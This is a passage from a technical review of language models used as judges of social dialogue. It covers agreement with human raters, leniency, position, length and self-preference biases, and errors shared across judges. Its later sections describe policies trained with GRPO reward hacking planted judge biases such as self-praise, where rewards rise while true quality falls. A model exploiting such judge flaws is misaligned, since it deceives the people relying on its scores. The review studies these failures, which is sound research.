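In the hard scenarios, where GPT-4 played with people, the GPT-4 judge scored the GPT-4 player lower than human raters did on goal completion (4.85 against 5.25), but higher on believability (9.25 against 8.48) and knowledge (2.80 against 1.53). Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would therefore not correct the judge. *MeditronFO* reached the same conclusion about Gemma-4-31B, which was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation but stricter on HealthBench's 34 general criteria.

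Leniency matters most when a judge's scores are near the top of the scale. *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of empathetic medical dialogue in Japanese, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate dialogues on seven qualities from 1 to 5. It gave a GPT model's dialogues between 4.97 and 5 on all seven, while crowd workers gave them lower scores. The judge's scores correlated moderately or strongly with the workers' for most of the other models, but not for this one. A judge that gives nearly every dialogue full marks can't show which of two strong systems is better.

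### Rare faults and near-perfect scores

The lowest correlations in the SOTOPIA study are partly due to how rarely the characters broke a rule or leaked a secret. Suppose people find a lie in 5 of 100 bicycle episodes, and the judge flags 2 episodes, one correctly and one wrongly. The judge and the people agree on 95 of the 100 episodes, but their scores correlate at only 0.29, assuming every lie lowers the score by the same number of points. Because lies are so rare, catching just one more of the five would raise the correlation to 0.50.

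*Sentipolis* (2026) tested simulated characters with emotions. It treats the agreement figures for its social-rules scores as uninformative because the sample that people rated contained almost no violations.

A judge can also agree with people often but have a low Cohen's kappa when most ratings are near the top of the scale. *ES-MemEval* (2026) compared a judge's scores with people's on 30 examples of emotional-support dialogue from two versions of a Mistral model. For one version, the scores were identical 70% of the time, and a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.57. For the other, the scores were identical 86.7% of the time, but the weighted kappa was only 0.19. People had rated nearly all of that version's dialogues very highly, which left little variation for the judge to match.

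In SOTOPIA, however, the judge's scores for secrets and social rules are also too lenient. Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's scores on each dimension fell between the lowest and highest human ratings. They usually did, or came close, on five dimensions, but were often much higher on secrets and social rules. For the three models in the leniency table, GPT-4 took off less than a fifth as many points for broken social rules as people did. Differences in the episodes rated may explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

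### Giving the judge an easier question

One way to improve agreement is to have people do the difficult part of judging in advance. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 273 conversations of up to ten turns, each ending with a request for a model to answer. In one, a user mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes. A good answer has to avoid nuts without a reminder.

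A judge that read the whole conversation with a general description of what counts as a pass agreed with human raters only about 37% of the time. People then wrote one yes-or-no question for each conversation, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. Given only that question and the model's answer, the judge agreed with human raters about 94% of the time, and more than 90% of the time for each of the four types of conversation in the test.

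Agreement of 37% on a pass-or-fail verdict is lower than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The human raters failed about 77% of the answers, so a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. To agree only 37% of the time, the judge must have passed at least half of the answers that the raters failed. The judging was again too lenient, probably because the judges often missed the same details as the models they were judging. GPT-4o, one of the two judges, passed only about 13% of these tests itself.

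The 94% agreement is impressive even after allowing for the high failure rate, since the published pass rates imply a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.83. But the researchers left out conversations for which even the yes-or-no question was too hard for current models, which raises the agreement. The method also takes a lot of work, with people spending an average of 74 minutes on each test example even when they started from a conversation that models had drafted.

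Writing questions in advance works best when a dialogue can fail in one known way. In the bicycle negotiation, one question could be "Did the buyer pay $150 or less?" It would be harder to write a question for every lie the buyer might tell.

### How newer judges compare with people

The models used as judges have changed several times since the SOTOPIA study, but few researchers have repeated it. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as their main judge for the final evaluation and justified the choice by citing the 2023 results for an older GPT-4. They also tried Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.1-70B as judges, and acknowledged that nobody had compared these judges' scores with human ratings on SOTOPIA's rubric.

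Most of the newer comparisons involve other kinds of dialogue, and many are small. Their results are hard to combine because each study uses its own rubric, raters and measure of agreement.

| Study | Dialogue | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Sentipolis* | Simulated social interaction | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 for believability and 0.83 for all scores pooled |
| *ES-MemEval* | Emotional support | Weighted kappa of 0.57 for one system and 0.19 for the other |
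| *MindTailor* | Emotional support | Same verdict as experts 49% to 69% of the time |
| *SOTOPIA-TOM* | Conversations with private information | People upheld 94.7% of the judge's decisions |

The *Sentipolis* result for believability is encouraging because it is close to the alpha of 0.81 among its human raters, who were graduate-level linguists. The pooled figure of 0.83 is harder to interpret. It is higher than the figure for any single dimension, probably because typical scores differ between dimensions. Matching those typical scores, such as the usually near-zero scores for social rules, raises a judge's pooled figure even if the judge can't distinguish good episodes from bad ones.

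*MindTailor* (2026) compared three judges with experts on emotional-support conversations. The judges chose between two systems or declared a tie, while the experts rated each system on a five-point scale and ranked it. To compare them, the researchers converted the experts' ratings into wins, losses and ties in two ways. Agreement ranged from 49% to 69%, depending on the judge and the conversion. Without ties, it ranged from 58% to 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best results were slightly below the agreement between people in MT-Bench, an earlier study of chatbot answers.

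Agreement also depends on what the judge scores. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), three trained annotators and GPT-4o used the same prompts and rubric to rate conversations about emotionally and ethically sensitive subjects on four dimensions. GPT-4o and the annotators agreed most on empathy and respectful tone. Both can show in the wording of a single reply, but checking whether a negotiator told the truth may require comparing statements many turns apart.

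The highest figure in the table comes from *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), which tests what characters reveal to whom. Two people read 30 transcripts and marked each of GPT-5.2's decisions as correct, incorrect or uncertain. They upheld 94.7% of the decisions overall but only 82.1% of those about privacy violations. These figures aren't comparable with agreement between independent ratings, because people who check a verdict may accept it more readily than they would have reached it themselves. The judge erred on the strict side, sometimes counting the mere mention of a topic as a leak. GPT-4 had tended to overlook leaks in the 2023 study, so the direction of a judge's errors can change with the model and the instructions.

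### Ranking systems, and checking against outcomes

Random errors mostly cancel out in an average, so a typical error of two points on a single episode shrinks to about 0.14 in the average of 200 episodes. This helps explain how GPT-4 could rank the three SOTOPIA systems in the same order as people did, despite correlations with human ratings as low as 0.22 on some dimensions. In MultiChallenge, the judge given yes-or-no questions ranked all six models in the same order as the human raters.

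A judge that agrees with human raters may still share their errors. Two 2026 studies avoid this problem by comparing a judge's scores with outcomes that a program can check.

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 social games, in which the rules decide who wins. A judge using SOTOPIA's rubric scored the transcripts, and its scores agreed with the game result in 92.5% of comparisons between two players, counting a tie in the scores as half an agreement. Ranking the models by their average score from the judge gave almost the same order as ranking them by game results (Spearman correlation 0.98). This is strong evidence that the judge can follow a long interaction, but success may be harder to judge in a conversation between friends than in a game, where the transcript usually makes it clear who is winning.

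In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built scenarios in which success depends on private facts. In one, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. He should check her slides if she can attend and present in her place if she can't, but only she knows whether she can. If Leo promises to take over without asking, he sounds supportive but may have agreed to the wrong plan. After each conversation, both characters separately record what they agreed. A program checks that the records match and that the plan satisfies both characters' private conditions, and a judge checks that the conversation supports the plan.

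Thirteen models each played 240 of these tasks. Of the conversations that scored at least 8 out of 10 for goal completion on SOTOPIA's rubric, 36% failed one or both checks. Twelve of the models had average goal scores between 9.12 and 9.75, although their success rates ranged from 50% to 83%. The Spearman correlation between goal scores and success rates, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.78, so the judge ranked the models broadly correctly but made some large errors. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash for goal completion, 9.61 against 9.54, but succeeded in 52% of its tasks, compared with 83% for Gemini.

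Success is a stricter standard than goal completion because the plan must suit both characters and their records must match. One of the two checks also relies on a language model, and in a small pilot two experts agreed with 82% of its decisions. On the other check, which a program does without a judge, GPT-5.6 Luna is still 13 percentage points behind Gemini 3.7 Flash.

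## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same dialogues, and the errors judges share

A team that plans to train on GPT-3.5's scores and test with GPT-4's would want to know how the two models score the same dialogues. The comparisons that established both as judges date from 2023. GPT-4 matched human judgments better in most of them, but its lead ranged from almost nothing to very large. On one large set of votes, the two models also agreed with each other more often than either agreed with people, which makes it harder to use one judge to check another.

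### Comparisons from 2023

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, each cast by a visitor choosing between two chatbots' answers to the same message. Each judge read every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. If its verdict changed, the researchers counted it as a tie.

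| | Agreement, all comparisons | Agreement, ties removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and people | 54% | 83% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 66% | 94% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

With ties removed, GPT-3.5 was only four points behind GPT-4. But it gave fewer clear verdicts, so removing ties left 1,567 of about 3,060 comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 1,944 for GPT-4. Those left for GPT-3.5 were probably the easier ones, which would inflate its 83%. In a separate test on 80 pairs of very similar answers, GPT-3.5 kept its verdict after the swap only 46% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4.

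The Arena votes cover single exchanges. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with expert raters in 85% of comparisons without ties, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (81%).

In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score single replies from Topical-Chat, a dataset of conversations that draw on supplied facts. The table gives the Pearson correlations between their scores and human ratings.

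| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Engagingness | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Groundedness (use of the supplied facts) | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The averages differ by only 0.001 before rounding. On other tasks, GPT-4 was far ahead. When the models checked whether one-sentence news summaries were true to the article, GPT-3.5's correlation with human judgments was 0.21 and GPT-4's was 0.56. The tie on chat replies is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5 could check a negotiation against the facts of the scenario. The study's GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, is also older than the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo.

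*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) tested both gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on whole dialogues and single replies. The average correlation between gpt-3.5-turbo's scores and the reference ratings was 0.64 for dialogues and 0.55 for replies. GPT-4's was 0.04 higher for dialogues and 0.09 higher for replies. Some of the reference ratings may have come from GPT-4 itself, which would exaggerate its lead.

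None of these studies used SOTOPIA's rubric. On that rubric, Zhou and colleagues published figures for one alternative to GPT-4, Llama-2.

| Dimension | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | none |
| Secrets | 0.22 | none |

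The missing values probably mean that Llama-2 gave every character the same score. Llama-2 beat chance by the most on believability, which a judge can assess partly from the style of the writing. It did much worse on goals and money, where a judge has to work out what the characters agreed to and compare that with what they wanted.

Zhou and colleagues give no such correlations for GPT-3.5 and do not say whether it was among the models that failed as judges in their pilot. They report the Llama-2 figures under a heading about models not based on GPT, so the failed judges may not have included GPT-3.5. Their paper therefore gives no evidence for or against GPT-3.5, which Li and colleagues chose as their training judge a year later.

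### Newer judges

By 2025, a judge did not have to be a large commercial model to match GPT-4's successors. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports results on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. GPT-4o chose the better answer 86.7% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, did so 87.0% of the time.

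Smaller models were still weaker, especially on difficult pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 81% on ordinary chat pairs, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. On the harder chat pairs it scored 50%, no better than chance, while GPT-4o scored 76%. Tested only on easy examples, the small model would have looked like a usable judge.

The most recent comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), tested three inexpensive language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on samples from seven datasets with human labels. One sample came from the Topical-Chat replies that Liu, Iter and colleagues used. On that sample, the models matched the human label exactly 59% to 66% of the time, and an individual rater matched the other raters' average 62% of the time.

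On whole dialogues from the FED dataset, the judges matched the label 47% to 57% of the time, compared with 65% for an individual rater. Part of this shortfall may be due to the judges' tendency to score lower than people. Across the datasets, the shortfall was largest on the criteria where the judges' scores were lowest relative to the labels, but this pattern disappeared once the researchers corrected for the judges' lower scoring.

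### Three kinds of disagreement

Two judges can disagree by a constant amount, at random, or about which dialogues are better. The table below uses invented scores from Judge A and Judge B for goal completion in five bicycle negotiations. It shows what Judge B's scores might look like in each case, with two runs of Judge B for random disagreement.

| Dialogue | Judge A | B: constant shift | B: scatter, run 1 | B: scatter, run 2 | B: different ranking |
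|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Mean | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Correlation with A | | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

With a constant shift, Judge B scores each dialogue two points higher than Judge A but ranks them the same way. Such a shift doesn't affect GRPO training unless it pushes scores against the end of the scale. If Judge B's scores were one point higher still, dialogues 4 and 5 would both get a 10.

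In practice, the shift between human and model ratings can be large. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on a set of learners' essays, people put 36% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, while none of the three language models put more than about 4% there.

If Judge B's scatter is random, its scores change from run to run. Averaging two runs raises the correlation with Judge A to 0.95, and more runs would raise it further. In a spot check of 82 items, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on 71. Luna's vendor fixes the temperature at 1, so users can't reduce the scatter by setting it to 0.

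In the last column, Judge B ranks the dialogues differently. Suppose the buyer in dialogue 1 is charming and pays $170, and the buyer in dialogue 5 is blunt and pays $145. Judge B gives the charming buyer the higher score. Comparing means would not reveal the problem because both judges have the same mean, and repeating the run would not reveal it because Judge B would give the same scores again. A policy trained on these scores would learn to be charming and overpay.

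Real judges combine all three, which we can write as

s = q + b + d + e

where s is the score, q is the quality people want to measure, b is the judge's constant shift, d is an error that depends on the dialogue and recurs in every run, and e is random scatter. Subtracting each judge's mean removes b, and averaging many runs removes most of e. If two judges still disagree after that, their values of d must differ. If they agree, their values of d may be small, or they may be large and alike.

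### Systematic errors and their sizes

Some recurring errors depend on features unrelated to quality. The easiest to demonstrate is a preference for an answer because of its position. In the test with 80 pairs of similar answers, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured whichever answer came first in 50% of cases and whichever came second in only 1%. GPT-4 favoured the first in 30% and the second in 5%. Claude-v1, another model of the time, favoured the first in 75%.

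These rates are high partly because GPT-3.5 wrote both answers to each question, so the two were often similar in quality. Adding three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive. A judge that scores one dialogue at a time, as in SOTOPIA, cannot favour one dialogue in a pair over the other.

The two GPT models differed much more in their preference for length. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items, and inserted the rephrased list before the original, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. The test is small, covers one crude kind of padding and uses models from 2023, so it is weak evidence of how large the problem is today. But it shows that two judges with similar overall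 agreement can differ greatly on one fault.

When Yu, Sun and colleagues trained their own judge, they guarded against both errors. In the first stage of training, they used GPT-4o's judgments only if it had chosen the correct answer in both orders. They also balanced the data so that the better answer was longer in half of the cases.

A judge may also favour its own text. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to establish a bias, since the judges also favoured some other models. Liu, Iter and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones even where people preferred the human-written ones. But people barely agreed about these summaries (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so it is hard to say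 whose preference was wrong.

The evidence for a preference for *similar* models is stronger. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked free-text answers from other models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers measured how similar two models were from their choices on multiple-choice versions of the same questions:

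κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and c_exp is the probability expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. The formula has the form of Cohen's kappa. A positive value means that the two models share more mistakes than independent models would.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, and generally higher for smaller judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% to 41%).

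In *SAGE* (Zhang and Jaitly, 2025), a method for training companionable chatbots, Mixtral 8x7B was both the starting point for the policy and the judge that selected the best of 16 candidate replies at each turn. If Mixtral favours replies that resemble its own, this selection would reinforce the resemblance.

Judges can also give credit for what the text only implies or asserts. If the bicycle buyer says "given its condition, I can offer $145", one judge might count that as a reason and another might want the worn chain mentioned. It is a more serious error to believe a buyer who falsely claims to have got the price it wanted. Zheng and colleagues measured a related error in mathematics. In 14 of 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct, and in at least one case it could solve the problem when asked separately. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 first worked out its own answer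 and that answer was included in the judging prompt.

The closest measurement for social dialogue comes from Kang and colleagues, who found that 36% of high-scoring conversations failed their checks on what the characters had agreed. Some of those failures had other causes, such as plans that conflicted with a private fact. Judges can also score too low. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that their judges may have given lower scores than people did partly because they applied the criteria too literally.

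### Why judges agree when they are wrong

The Arena figures allow a rough estimate of how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contradicted the same human vote. With ties removed, GPT-4 contradicted people in 13% of comparisons and GPT-3.5 in 17%, and the two judges contradicted each other in 6%. There are only two possible verdicts, so the share in which both judges contradicted the person is

(13% + 17% − 6%) / 2 = 12%

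If the two judges' errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 2% of comparisons (13% × 17%). The estimate is rough because the two percentages come from slightly different sets of comparisons.

Some of these shared "errors" reflect the voter's taste rather than a mistake by the judges. Each vote came from one person, and someone with unusual taste would disagree with both judges even when the judges were right. Measuring shared mistakes properly requires questions with known answers.

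*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other set, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well. But the size of the overlap matters more than its cause to a team that relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

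Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. Among the 71 models, sharing a developer was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with more than 5 points. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had stated any connection between them.

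Kim and colleagues then used the strongest model from each of several companies as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A weaker model gives more wrong answers, so more of its answers can be wrongly marked correct. This may be one reason GPT-4 overrated Llama-2 more than the stronger players in SOTOPIA, but conversations have no answer key to test this against.

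Rao and Callison-Burch looked for the same effect in judges' scores. They tested the three language models and two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Four of their datasets contain dialogue. The table gives the average weighted kappa for Jev and the three language models.

| Dialogues | Judges with each other | Judges with human labels | One rater with the others |
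|---|---|---|---|
| FED, single replies | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FED, whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Topical-Chat replies | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| PersonaChat replies | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed with each other more than with the labels on all four. Noisy labels could produce this pattern even if the judges were always right, so the researchers also looked at individual mistakes. They took the 12 errors Jev was most confident about from each of the seven datasets with graded scales. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. The expected rate for independent errors was 50%, based on how often each model gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider's most confident errors, the observed rate was 87% and the expected rate was 48%.

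Switching to each vendor's more expensive model reduced the share of Jev's errors that were repeated only to 95%, and asking the original models to reason for longer raised it to 97%. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because on the datasets with several raters, the raters had disagreed with each other about 62 of Jev's 72 errors.

Several causes could produce errors this similar. The judges may have learned from similar text, or from each other's outputs. For example, a close relative of GPT-5.6 Luna labelled some of the Decider's training data. The rubric may also be incomplete. If human raters followed a convention that it leaves out, every judge that reads only the rubric will differ from the raters in the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch could not separate these explanations with their data.

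### Checking one judge with another

A second judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the Arena comparisons where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed, the human judge disagreed with both about 13% of the time (12/94). People disagreed with GPT-4 just as often when its verdicts were taken on their own, so agreement from GPT-3.5 was no reason to trust GPT-4 more. If the two models' errors had been independent, people would have disagreed with their shared verdicts only about 3% of the time.

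The same problem affects a held-out judge. If its scores rise along with the training judge's, the policy may have improved, or it may be exploiting an error that both judges make. The risk is greatest when one judge learned from the other, as in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, where one policy received undeservedly high scores from both gpt-oss-120b and a judge trained to imitate it.

Choosing a held-out judge from another company helps, but perhaps not much. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Adding judges has the same limitation. Rao and Callison-Burch took the median of their judges' scores and found no clear improvement over the most accurate single judge. Reporting results under several judges, as Wang and colleagues did, protects against a fault in one judge but not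 against one they all share.

A team with human labels for a sample of dialogues can count how many of the training judge's mistakes the held-out judge repeats. If the training judge overrates 40 bicycle negotiations and the held-out judge also overrates 34 of them, the held-out judge catches only 6 of the 40 errors, even if its overall agreement with people is high. The sample should include dialogues from the trained policy, because training may have made a rare shared error common.

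## How a judge's errors change what a policy learns

Two judges can make equally large errors on a sample of dialogues and still train very different policies. The result depends most on whether the policy can raise its score by repeating whatever caused the error.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine a judge's constant shift and its recurring errors into a single bias term:

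J = r + B + ε

where J is the score, r is the true quality, B is the bias and ε is random noise. In these terms, reward hacking means that training raises the average of B while the average of r stays flat or falls.

### A constant shift

Suppose four bicycle episodes deserve goal-completion scores of 3, 5, 6 and 8. The table gives their GRPO advantages when the judge is accurate and when it is too lenient.

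| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Advantages | −1.39 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| Scores two points too high | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Advantages | −1.39 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| Scores three points too high, up to the limit of 10 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Advantages | −1.52 | −0.17 | 0.51 | 1.18 |

Adding two points to every score also raises the mean by two, so the extra points cancel when GRPO subtracts the mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the effect of shrinking all the differences between scores by the same factor. A judge that halved every difference, giving 6.5, 7.5, 8 and 9, would therefore produce the same advantages as the accurate one. In the last row, however, the scores reach the end of the scale, and the best episode loses part of its lead.

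*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) includes a case with a real judge, a Claude Haiku model. At the start of training, the judge's reward averaged 0.884, while an exact check gave 0.731. The researchers expected reward hacking but found no measurable harm. On the training data, the judge's scores were too high overall but ranked the outputs mostly correctly. This is a single case, but it fits the arithmetic.

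### Random error

The effect of random error is easiest to calculate for *best-of-n* selection, in which the policy produces n dialogues for a scenario and the judge picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. A dialogue that scores s standard deviations above average then has an expected quality r·s standard deviations above average. The expected gain from choosing the best of n is therefore

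gain = r · mₙ

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 dialogues, mₙ is 1.77. With a correlation of 0.71, GPT-4's figure for goal completion in SOTOPIA, the gain is 1.25 standard deviations. With Llama-2's 0.24, it is 0.42. A perfect judge would gain 0.56 by choosing between just two dialogues, and Llama-2 would need several million per scenario to match what GPT-4 achieves with 16.

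Both estimates are probably too high. The SOTOPIA correlations are calculated across many scenarios, while selection depends on how well the judge separates attempts at the same scenario. In Landesberg's test, the correlation within prompts predicts that selection would capture 27% of the possible gain. It captured 21%, perhaps partly because the judge gave so many ties.

The gain stays positive and grows with n, however small r is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a version of this for a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, true quality always rises with the score, but only by a fraction r² of the score's rise. That fraction is about half when the correlation r is 0.71 and 6% when it is 0.24. A noisy judge's scores therefore overstate how much the policy has improved, even when it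 really has improved.

Reinforcement learning behaves similarly. Noise gives some bad attempts a positive advantage, but these mistakes push the policy in different directions and largely cancel over many groups. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures how much information remains despite the noise with an index J, which equals 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. A judge that accepts 30% of bad dialogues and rejects 20% of good ones has a J of 0.5, and a judge that guesses has a J of 0. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with a prediction that noise mainly affects how fast the policy learns, as long as the verdicts are better than guessing.

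Slower learning can still lower the final reward when the training budget is fixed. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the true reward ended at 0.821 with a noise level of 0.05, close to the result without noise, but at 0.678 with 0.15 and 0.641 with 0.30. When the researchers removed the clipping that limits the size of each update, the reward at the 0.15 noise level ended at only 0.083. Noise is therefore relatively harmless only if the training method is stable.

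### Errors the policy can produce at will

A language-model judge's errors are rarely pure noise, because many of them depend on features of the text. Suppose the judge's score is the sum of the buyer's bargaining skill and the buyer's warmth towards the seller, which vary independently between dialogues, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If warmth has no effect on true quality, it acts as noise. The score's correlation with quality is then 1/√2, or 0.71, and choosing the highest-scoring of 16 dialogues raises quality by an average of 1.25, as before.

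Now suppose that warmth does matter. A cold buyer annoys the seller and a gushing one gives money away, so true quality is skill minus 0.4 times the square of warmth. The judge still awards a point for every unit of warmth. Compared with a random dialogue, one that scores s standard deviations above average has an expected quality of

0.71·s − 0.2·(s² − 1)

The first term is the extra skill that a high score indicates, and the second is the loss in quality from the warmth that comes with it. Expected quality rises until s reaches 1.77 and then falls. The table shows the effect on selection, with quality in standard deviations of skill.

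| Dialogues to choose from | Judge's score for its pick | True gain if warmth is harmless | True gain if excess warmth does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 0.72 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0.57 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 2.30 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | −0.06 |

The true quality of the dialogue the judge scores highest peaks when it is chosen from about 20, and falls as the pool grows. With 10,000 dialogues, the top-scoring one is slightly worse than one picked at random. A routine check against human ratings would not reveal this problem. On a random sample of dialogues, this judge's scores correlate with true quality at 0.62, and in SOTOPIA, GPT-4's correlation with human ratings was clearly higher than that only on goal completion.

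Selection can only find the warmest dialogues that the policy already produces, but reinforcement learning can go further. Each update makes warm dialogues more common, so the next group is warmer on average. Warmth is also easier to add than skill, because a few phrases are enough, whereas better bargaining may be beyond a small model. The policy can't learn to exploit pure noise in the scores, because the noise isn't tied to any feature that the policy can repeat.

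### Planting a bias in a judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested this by adding a known error to a reward:

reward = clean score + 0.5·b

One copy of Qwen3.5-27B gave the clean score by applying a rubric. Another copy checked the response for one irrelevant trait and set b to 1 if it found the trait and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on the sum of the clean score and b, and tracked the two separately. They tried four traits: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, and a fixed format. They did one run per trait on HealthBench and one on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

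In six of the eight runs, the reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The two exceptions were the runs that rewarded blessings on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. The researchers suggest that these traits were so rare in those runs that the policy would have needed more training to find the bonus.

| Task | Rewarded trait | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began | Test score after training |
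|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The test scores for the VerInstruct runs come from IFBench, a test of instruction following, and those for the other runs come from HealthBench. Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Training on the clean score alone raised these to 33.3 and 47.4. All six hacked policies scored lower than that, and four scored lower than the policy had before training.

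The odds ratio compares how often the trait appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the trait was more common in successful responses. Hacking generally began sooner when the ratio was higher, probably because ordinary learning made the trait more common before the bonus had much effect. Politeness might spread this way in a negotiation, since good buyers are often polite anyway. Six runs with one small policy are limited evidence, although the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

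The traits also differed in how quickly they spread after hacking began. In five runs, their frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The fixed format on VerInstruct spread more slowly. It was also the hardest trait for Qwen3-4B to produce on request, with a success rate of 66%, compared with 95% to 100% for the others.

A separate benchmark did not always reveal the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the policy that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored higher (10.5) than the one trained on the clean score (8.5). The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge shares some of the preferences the self-praising policy had learned to exploit.

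Because the researchers planted the biases, the experiment can't show how often real judges have biases this large. They counted a response as successful if its clean score was above 0.5, so a bonus of 0.5 was large. But real judges can have strong biases too, such as GPT-3.5's preference for padded lists.

### How fast quality can fall

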